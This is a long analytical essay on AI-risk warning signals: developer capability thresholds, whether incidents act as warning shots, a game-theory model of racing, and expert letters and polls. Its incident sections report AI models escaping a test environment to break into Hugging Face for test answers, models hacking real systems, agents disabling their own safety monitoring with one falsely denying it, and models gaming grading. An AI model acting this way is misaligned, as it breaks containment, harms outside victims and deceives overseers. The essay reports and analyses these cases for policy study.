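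OpenAI was also less prepared than it could have been. When OpenAI published the two-threshold scheme in 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the company for not having worked out its response to Critical capability. By the time a model reached that threshold, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Responsibility for the framework was in dispute too. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

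As a fire alarm, the August statement was clear, public and tied to an action. It came too late for OpenAI to finish the safeguards before the dangerous model existed, but early enough to finish them before customers got it. Only people who worked for OpenAI were obliged to act on it. A company threshold is worth having, but it doesn't oblige anyone outside the company to respond.

### A threshold met by forecast

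Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 according to Anthropic, handles lateness differently, at least for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the wording. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also crosses it if it comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have otherwise. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce further acceleration.

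The words "or expect" allow the company to act on a forecast. Scores on finished models show how fast research was going some months earlier, so a developer that waits for them will always react months late.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are consistent because the earlier judgment covered only that model, while the later one covered the whole company's direction.

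This was arguably the most important threshold any developer had yet reported crossing, but hardly anyone could have noticed because Anthropic disclosed it in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The amendments also show that Anthropic became less confident that it would notice such a change in advance. In October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

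Outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it redacted forecasts from the material that METR could publish. Acting on a forecast can avoid the delay of waiting for a test score, but other people have to take the forecast on trust, whereas they can reproduce a score. Disclosing the forecast to a regulator would reduce this problem, even if Anthropic kept it from rivals.

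Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for misconduct by people or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research and to assess its models' alignment systematically. Its policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

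### Jumps between tests

These margins all depend on ability growing at a fairly even pace. Suppose the latest model is at 20% of the critical level and the next is ten times as capable. An alert set at 35% will then give no advance notice, because the first model to pass it will be at twice the critical level.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 was still below the company's higher threshold for biology, which concerns novel weapons, but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its case on misaligned AI.

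So far the record is mixed. OpenAI's models went from 27% on a hacking exercise to a High rating and then a Critical one in a year, but at each stage the company could see that the next was likely. ARC-AGI-3 looks more like a jump, though several new models came out in the months between its launch and its solution. More frequent testing would help if the ability grows during a long training run, since the company could stop partway. It wouldn't help if a new method suddenly made existing models much more capable.

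Several laws and proposals instead measure the size of a training run, which is simpler but no longer tracks ability well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities. He also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Barnett and Besiroglu had chosen 10³⁰ operations, ten thousand times as many, as a milestone on the way to AGI.

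The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied only above 10²⁶ operations, so on Kaplan's account it would have missed most of those models. Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A legislature that wants its threshold to keep covering equally capable models has to define it by capability and pay somebody other than the developer to measure it.

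## Can a harmful incident serve as the alarm?

A test score shows only what a model could do, so legislators can easily put off responding to it. Many people in AI policy expect governments to act only after a warning shot, an incident that falls short of catastrophe. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some security experts thought government action would take a "Three Mile Island for AI". A July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's own models may qualify as a warning shot.

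### What has to go right

For an incident to produce an effective response, roughly eight conditions have to hold.

1. The incident is likely enough to happen at all.
2. It is timely, coming before the point of no return.
3. It is visceral, so that people feel it as well as hear about it.
4. It is sudden. People get used to a harm that grows slowly.
5. It is unexpected, at least to those whose minds it needs to change.
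6. People attribute it to AI. For this purpose, what they believe matters more than the true cause.
7. It causes a backlash against further AI development, and not a rush to build more.
8. A response is available, meaning a worked-out policy with well-placed people ready to argue for it.

If each of the eight conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all of them would hold only 17% of the time. The real odds are probably better, because a sudden event is also more likely to be visceral. An incident that meets most of the conditions might still do some good, but even an enormous disaster could fail to meet one or two of them.

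A pandemic that somebody started with AI's help would certainly be visceral, but it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still argue about where covid came from, and a pathogen might carry no sign that AI had helped design it. The culprit could have spread the work over several accounts, or used a model whose developer kept no records. Even if investigators proved AI's role, governments would want AI to help develop vaccines and watch for the next outbreak.

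Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI, but they often don't disrupt daily life. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack got little attention outside the security field. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline was less sophisticated and didn't reach the pipeline's controls, yet the company shut the pipeline down and Americans queued for petrol. A similar attack by AI agents would get plenty of attention, but some of the resulting money and effort would go into AI for defence, which could speed up AI development.

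### Whether to count on one

Early writers on AI risk mostly expected no warning shots, because they thought an AI clever enough to be dangerous would hide its aims until it could take over. That now looks less certain. Developers replace models every few months, and a model that expected to be replaced might act before it was strong enough to succeed. Models are also far better at some things than others, so one could be capable enough to attempt a takeover and still bungle it.

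If such failures do come first, governments won't have to act so far ahead of the danger. Officials who refuse to regulate on the basis of a forecast may be willing to do so after a failure has happened. It would then make sense to draft policies now and agree on what would count as a warning shot, since an ambiguous incident could easily lead to a bad law or to none. But people who have a bill ready may start to want an incident, and lose others' trust by exaggerating weak evidence.

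Some campaigners for a pause think it is a mistake even to hope for a warning shot. They find it callous to wish for deaths, and they doubt that the deaths would achieve much. If an AI that runs intensive-care equipment killed several thousand patients, one hospital might blame a power cut, another might blame a software update, and a few relatives might suspect murder. Most people would have moved on by the time investigators found the cause. On this view, an incident alarms only people who already know what it would mean, so campaigners have to do the same teaching whether or not one is coming. This is in some tension with the fifth condition, because the ideal audience would understand the danger well enough to recognise it, but not expect it so firmly that it came as no surprise.

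Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, so people can disagree about whether the incident was a narrow escape or just a bug that has been fixed. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, so people found the threats funny and made memes about them. Serious industrial accidents often follow a similar pattern, known as normalisation of deviance. A fault does no harm at first, so staff conclude that it is harmless and ignore warnings that the official accident report later lists.

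This is a strong argument against waiting for a warning that nobody could dispute. It doesn't show that near misses never persuade anyone, because Three Mile Island did.

*Will there be warning shots?*, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that people would respond badly even to a clear warning. An AI stupid enough to fail is not the kind that could kill everyone, so people may draw the wrong lesson from its failure. If a terrorist used AI to make a plague, companies could blame the terrorist or say that a smarter model would have refused to help.

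Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with covid. Whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, the possibility that it did was a good reason to ban the riskiest experiments on viruses, which few scientists perform and have brought little benefit. Yet as of August 2025 such research continued largely unrestricted. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies could learn from a disaster as engineers do. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA traced its probable causes, and six of the seven crews it later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. AI companies can't trace misbehaviour to its source in this way, so they retrain the model until the misbehaviour becomes rare.

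They do allow that a small disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were ready to use it. Their precedent is the American invasion of Iraq. Officials who already wanted to invade used the September 11 attacks as justification, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. This shows how much preparation can achieve after a shock, but also that the best-prepared people may want something the shock doesn't justify.

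A more hopeful view is that the alarm doesn't require deaths. Concern about AI grew for more than fifteen years without a disaster, and grew especially fast in 2026. Politicians can often wait for a disaster before acting because it will mostly hurt other people, but an AI that escaped human control could kill them too. If they understood this, small incidents and deliberate campaigning might be enough to make them act. As supporters of this view point out, governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off, but their first response was to build them.

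### A race that fear doesn't slow

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that a warning shot would slow the race to AGI even if everyone understood it. In Tan's model, two rivals can each launch AGI first, at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the slower rival gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D, no matter who launched it. The leader can therefore expect

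(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. As long as S is below one half, leading is better than following whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π),

however large D is. But the leader expects to gain from launching, compared with a world in which nobody launches, only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

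Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each player launches despite expecting to lose by it.

Suppose I is 1, D is 100, π is 80% and the winner takes everything. Each player would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than 1.25, but launching has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 26.25. If both players then conclude from a warning shot that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, launching has a positive expected value only above 51.25, but each player would still rather lead than follow above 1.25.

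The problem gets worse if each player thinks the other is more careless, because fear of the rival's catastrophe is then a reason to launch first. If both put their own chance of a safe launch at 80% and the rival's at 79%, the value at which they start racing falls from 1.25 to zero, so a frightening incident could speed up the race.

The cancellation depends on assuming that if one player holds back, the other will launch anyway. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. The truth about AI may lie somewhere in between. Let q be the probability that the rival launches if the first player doesn't, and suppose that otherwise nobody launches. If the winner takes everything, racing is better only when

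V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π.

With q at 100%, this is Tan's result. At 90%, racing starts at a value of 3.75, which rises to 6.25 if D doubles. At 50%, doubling D raises it from 13.75 to 26.25. So fear of catastrophe affects the decision to race as soon as each player sees some chance that the other will hold back. Tan cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which the players choose before the race begins and a large enough danger can make restraint stable. Tan thinks that model no longer applies because the race has already begun.

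The point at which racing starts also depends on the winner-takes-all assumption. If the slower player were guaranteed 40% of the prize, racing would start at 6.25 instead of 1.25, and with an equal split neither player would have a reason to race.

Tan also considers only how warning shots affect D. An incident might instead persuade people that developers have less control over their models than they thought, which lowers π. In Tan's formula, cutting π from 80% to 40% raises the value at which racing starts from 1.25 to 2.5, which is still far too low.

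Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could share the winnings, or make a developer deposit money that it would forfeit by launching without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would risk the deposit, so this cost wouldn't cancel out. To make private decisions match the interests of both players, the deposit would have to be 2D. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still help.

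### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's later technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity linked to this kind of test, but on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it |
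| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes an affected internal system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Models under test reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | They break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion earlier that week, discloses it without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity |
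| 20 July | It tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |
| 21 July | It tells the public |

The public therefore learned who was responsible ten days after the break-in began, much sooner than the three months outsiders waited for Anthropic's figures on research speed. But the victim had already disclosed the break-in by then. OpenAI noticed only after someone notified the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

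The June alert resembles the smoke-filled room experiment. Staff saw something odd, investigated it and let the test continue. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### A warning of what?

Peter Wallich, who used to work for the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that the incident was "a clear warning shot". Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, said it should be a wake-up call about losing control of AI. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called it a wake-up call, according to it-daily. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the AI critic Gary Marcus agreed that it should be one and called for a slowdown or a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", NDTV reports.

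Others drew lessons that had little to do with controlling AI. Axios treated the incident as a warning to people who defend computer networks. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Kahn and Forlini that it showed the need for open models without restrictions. His company had used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because leading American ones kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but his company did face this problem.

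Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI switched off safeguards, set up its containment badly, and then described the failure in a way that advertised its models' capabilities. Klonick rejects the story of a machine going rogue. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at Bavaria's media lab, similarly told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that talk of AI going rogue shifts the blame from the company to the model.

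Klonick is right that OpenAI's staff made mistakes, but nobody there asked the models to attack another company, and a safe way of developing AI has to withstand ordinary carelessness. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. When its author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, posted about the incident on Bluesky, people replied that it was a marketing stunt, that software has no intentions, or that the models were copying science fiction. The break-in would still have happened even if the last two claims were true.

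The economist Tyler Cowen offered a better reason for calm in Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026). The incident came sooner than he had expected, which was a reason to worry more, but as far as anyone could tell it had hurt nobody, so the net effect on how much to worry was unclear. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* replied that a patient diagnosed with early cancer shouldn't conclude that cancer is mild because the first symptom is a mild cough.

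The reply is persuasive, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone had put the chance that AI would ever attack a company unprompted at 20%, and the harm from such attacks, if they began, at 100 units. The expected harm was 20 units. Now that an attack has happened, the chance is 100%, so that person would have to cut their estimate of the harm by more than 80% to be less worried than before. One break-in by models that were looking for test answers is not nearly enough evidence for a cut that large.

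Against the eight conditions, the incident did fairly well on the early ones and worse on the last two.

| Condition | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Likely | It happened |
| Timely | Probably, though perhaps only a year or so before AI could replace AI researchers |
| Visceral | For Altman and others in the industry; most people's lives went on as before |
| Sudden | Yes, the main facts came out within a week |
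| Unexpected | To many people, though safety researchers had predicted something like it for years |
| Attributed to AI | Yes, although critics blamed OpenAI's staff more than its models |
| Backlash | Mixed, with calls to slow down and calls for more AI in defence |
| Response available | For a shutdown law, yes; for an international halt, no |

### What changed afterwards

The two-week pause in training was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The company also extended its monitoring beyond the riskiest work. It was a little inconsistent about why, saying that the incident and Astra's hacking ability had both added urgency but telling reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

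Tan's model fits some of this. Axios reported that Altman was in Washington in the week after the disclosure, pressing for a speedy rollout of OpenAI's latest model, and Astra went on sale about six weeks after the disclosure. But OpenAI accepted a costly delay, perhaps because some of the damage fell on OpenAI alone. One security researcher asked why any business would trust it with sensitive data again. A loss of that kind, like Tan's deposit, doesn't cancel out. Klonick and Marcus also want companies to be liable for the harm their models do, so all three writers support much the same remedy, even though they disagree about what the danger is.

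Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut their models down. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the break-in. People who favour preparation recommend having a bill ready like this for when an incident draws attention. But the bill's reporting requirement probably wouldn't have covered this incident, because it applies only to certain serious events that happen outside structured testing.

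Industry organised just as fast. Six days after the disclosure, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to build open AI tools for defence. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort for open models. Either way, the incident led to more AI rather than less.

The response most relevant to Tan's argument was an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for slowing development. If each company learns that its rivals would also like to slow down, q falls and the fear of catastrophe starts to matter. Astral Codex Ten calculates that the letter raised Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points. That is one forecaster's reaction, and the organisers might have published the letter even without the hack.

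Astral Codex Ten expects further incidents to help, since most people accept an obvious problem only once it has started. It adds that a real superintelligence would avoid giving such warnings, so incidents provide a few extra chances at most. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thought the response so far was too small. He told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take more than one company's temporary pause (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

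### Concern or habit?

Similar incidents involving other developers' models soon became public. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they did. In August, Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

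In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If OpenAI had told the government immediately, Australia would have been warned before the attack on Hugging Face.

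In principle, each new case should increase concern. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that AI companies can't reliably contain their models, and that a break-in is four times as likely in a given period if they can't. One break-in raises the 20% to 50%, a second to 80% and a third to 94%. The true increase is smaller if the cases aren't independent, and these weren't entirely independent, since one company's disclosure encourages others to search their records. But a run of minor incidents is also evidence that incidents tend to be minor, so it will worry people who pay most attention to how often incidents happen and reassure those who pay most attention to the damage.

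Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to relax, treating each slightly more competent escape attempt as old news until one succeeds. In its statement of 21 July 2026, OpenAI already said that it expected such intrusions to become more common, which would make each one less surprising. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents (Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, 2026), more than most people could keep track of. Days later it described two more, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring and one had falsely denied doing so. The company had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These cases are arguably more worrying than a theft of test answers, but they had no outside victim to make them vivid.

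So far, lawmakers seem to have become more concerned. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini in July that the Hugging Face incident might not lead to regulation by itself, but that together with the alarm over Mythos in April it showed a clear trend. In July the Kill Switch Act left incidents during testing out of its reporting rules. By December the SAFE AI Act proposed government testing even before internal use. Experts' warnings and an election also came between the two bills, so the change can't be attributed to the incidents alone.

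Getting used to alerts may be a bigger danger inside the companies, where staff see far more of them than the public does and most turn out to be false alarms. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June had investigated the alert and made a judgement that probably seemed reasonable. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would have required them to stop the test unless they could show the alert was false.

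## Have warnings from experts made it acceptable to act?

An employee worried about a test result can tell a manager, but worried people elsewhere can find out how many others agree with them only through a public warning. AI researchers have issued several such warnings since 2023, asking for very different things.

### Four public statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no major laboratory paused and no government forced one to. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched an AI company that July.

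In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause "made little sense" at the time because the models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone in a serious way. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. This objection is good if only researchers could have used the time, but governments could have spent it hiring evaluators and tracking advanced chips. Three years later, none had finished that work.

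In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps towards global governance of AI and said that the alarm bells were "loudest from the developers who designed it". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that he presented the warning as the view of experts in general, although experts disagreed deeply about whether AGI would be dangerous, or would even transform society.

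Warnings about AI then became less acceptable, even as the evidence for them apparently grew stronger. In mid-October 2025 the White House accused Anthropic of fearmongering after one of its co-founders wrote that policymakers were underestimating existential risks, according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* (2025). The following January, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Amodei's complaint that alarm about AI had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and then gone out of fashion, while the real danger had come considerably closer.

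The third statement came out later in October 2025. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. They included faith leaders and actors as well as AI scientists, according to Hardin (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement. A signatory writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, says more than 800 prominent figures signed. No country had imposed such a ban by December 2026.

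*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,171 signatories at one count and more than 1,300 by early August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept each of them from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The Decoder noted that they wanted to be able to slow down if necessary and did not call for a pause.

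John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. He was deliberately trying to serve the second function of a fire alarm, but recognizing a possible need for coordination is much weaker than agreeing that action is due.

Senior people at the leading laboratories were more willing to back the two statements that asked for least. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the one-sentence statement, and Amodei signed the July one, but none of the three signed the call for a pause or the call for a ban. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Organisers of such statements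 probably have to choose between making a strong request and getting signatories whom a sceptic can't dismiss as outsiders. Politicians can still go further than the signatories did. Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman, endorsed the July statement and also called for clear and mandatory rules.

### Resignations and agreement from inside

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call their safety work fake, but thought it was inadequate given the competitive pressure on the companies, whose researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to move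 faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was doing what it could but had not yet worked out how to align a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

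Those replies were arguably more unusual than the resignation. Several well-known researchers had already left companies over safety, starting with Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, but Hubinger and Marks spoke freely under their own names while still employed. Colleagues with similar private worries could now see that senior people shared them and were willing to say so.

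People who agreed about the danger still disagreed about whether to stay at frontier AI companies. *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026) addressed researchers Yoshua Bengio had trained and others who had trained on his work. Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, admitted that he had long believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes Benton's move from Anthropic to METR. Benton thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as bad as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

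If one researcher leaves and the company carries on regardless, the main effect may be one fewer person to notice a dangerous result or argue for stopping a test. If enough researchers leave together, the company may have to slow down. Bengio's call therefore faces the same coordination problem as a pause, but among researchers instead of companies.

In November the warnings became more specific about time. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Because "high" is imprecise, his forecast will be hard to score even after the three years have passed.

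On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

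The April 2022 forum post called for action, and its author apologised for the call within days. Four and a half years later, one of the most respected researchers in the field could give a broadly similar warning from a public stage, and newspapers reported it as news.

### Why one warning reached a hundred million people

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about a million views in two days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) doubts that Coxon's argument explains the difference, since more senior people had already made the same argument.

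One explanation is that the public already disliked the AI industry for other reasons. Opponents of data centres became a majority for the first time in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Hinton had no such anger to build on in 2023, when most people were still amazed by ChatGPT.

The other, less flattering explanation is what economists call an information cascade, in which people sensibly stop relying on their own judgement because so many others seem to agree. Suppose each person gets a private hint about whether a danger is real, and the hint is right two times in three. If the first two people announce that it is real, a third whose own hint points the other way should still side with them, because two hints outweigh one, and so should everyone after that. A million people may then agree on the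 strength of two hints. If the danger is equally likely to be real or not, and people who are torn follow their own hint, one cascade in five settles on the wrong answer, no matter how many people join it. A majority vote among a hundred people who each followed their own hint would almost never be wrong.

Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. The number of views is therefore weak evidence that Coxon is right. Agreement from Hubinger, Marks and Benton is better evidence because they work on the problem, though as colleagues they have probably influenced one another. But a cascade can create something close to common knowledge. After 115 million views, anyone who mentions the warning can assume that the listener has heard it and won't find it strange to bring up.

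Some politicians had raised the alarm before the post, so its political effect is easy to overstate. Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On the same day, state legislators described the summer's incidents as "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Within about two days of the post, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty.

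### Voters and the president

By autumn, most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC poll, found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

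These figures show that worry is common, but not that the experts caused it. People can also be "somewhat concerned" about something without wanting to give up much to prevent it. The polls measure what people think, whereas common knowledge depends on what people believe *others* think. A pollster could measure that by asking respondents to guess how many other people are worried. If most people were worried but guessed that few others were, publishing the true figure might do more to make it acceptable to act than another expert letter.

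Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots in the November midterm campaign, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favour AI safety did well, and the industry's groups did poorly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* said in its headline that the midterms had favoured candidates who back AI regulation. Some of this may reflect a very good year for Democrats. Still, candidates learned that they could support regulation without obviously being punished for it.

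President Trump's position changed more in tone than in substance. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

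Officials find it harder to work openly on a danger the president calls a hoax, so even the change in tone matters. But Trump would still have to sign any of the bills now before Congress, or their replacements next year, unless supporters had the votes to override a veto.

### Motives, present harms and later dates

Companies may profit from warning that their own products are dangerous. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen accused some chief executives of wanting regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. The signatory writing for RUSI makes nearly the opposite accusation, that chief executives who used to admit the extinction risk now obscure it in the hope of *avoiding* regulation. Each could be right about some companies at some times, but commercial interest can hardly explain both the warnings and the silence unless somebody says in advance which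 one it should lead to.

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the person has to give something up to make it. Suppose a listener starts with even odds that the person warning is sincere. If 90% of sincere executives would issue a public warning, and 60% of cynical ones would too because talk of danger makes a product sound powerful, hearing one raises the chance of sincerity only to 60%. If 5% of sincere researchers would give up their shares to warn people but only 0.5% of cynical ones would, seeing a researcher do so raises the chance to 91%. These percentages are invented, but Coxon did leave two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still has shares in OpenAI, so his case isn't a perfect test of sincerity, and a sincere person can still be wrong.

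The commercial objection is stronger against a company's proposed remedy. Amodei's essay proposed three steps: independent evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says these proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public.

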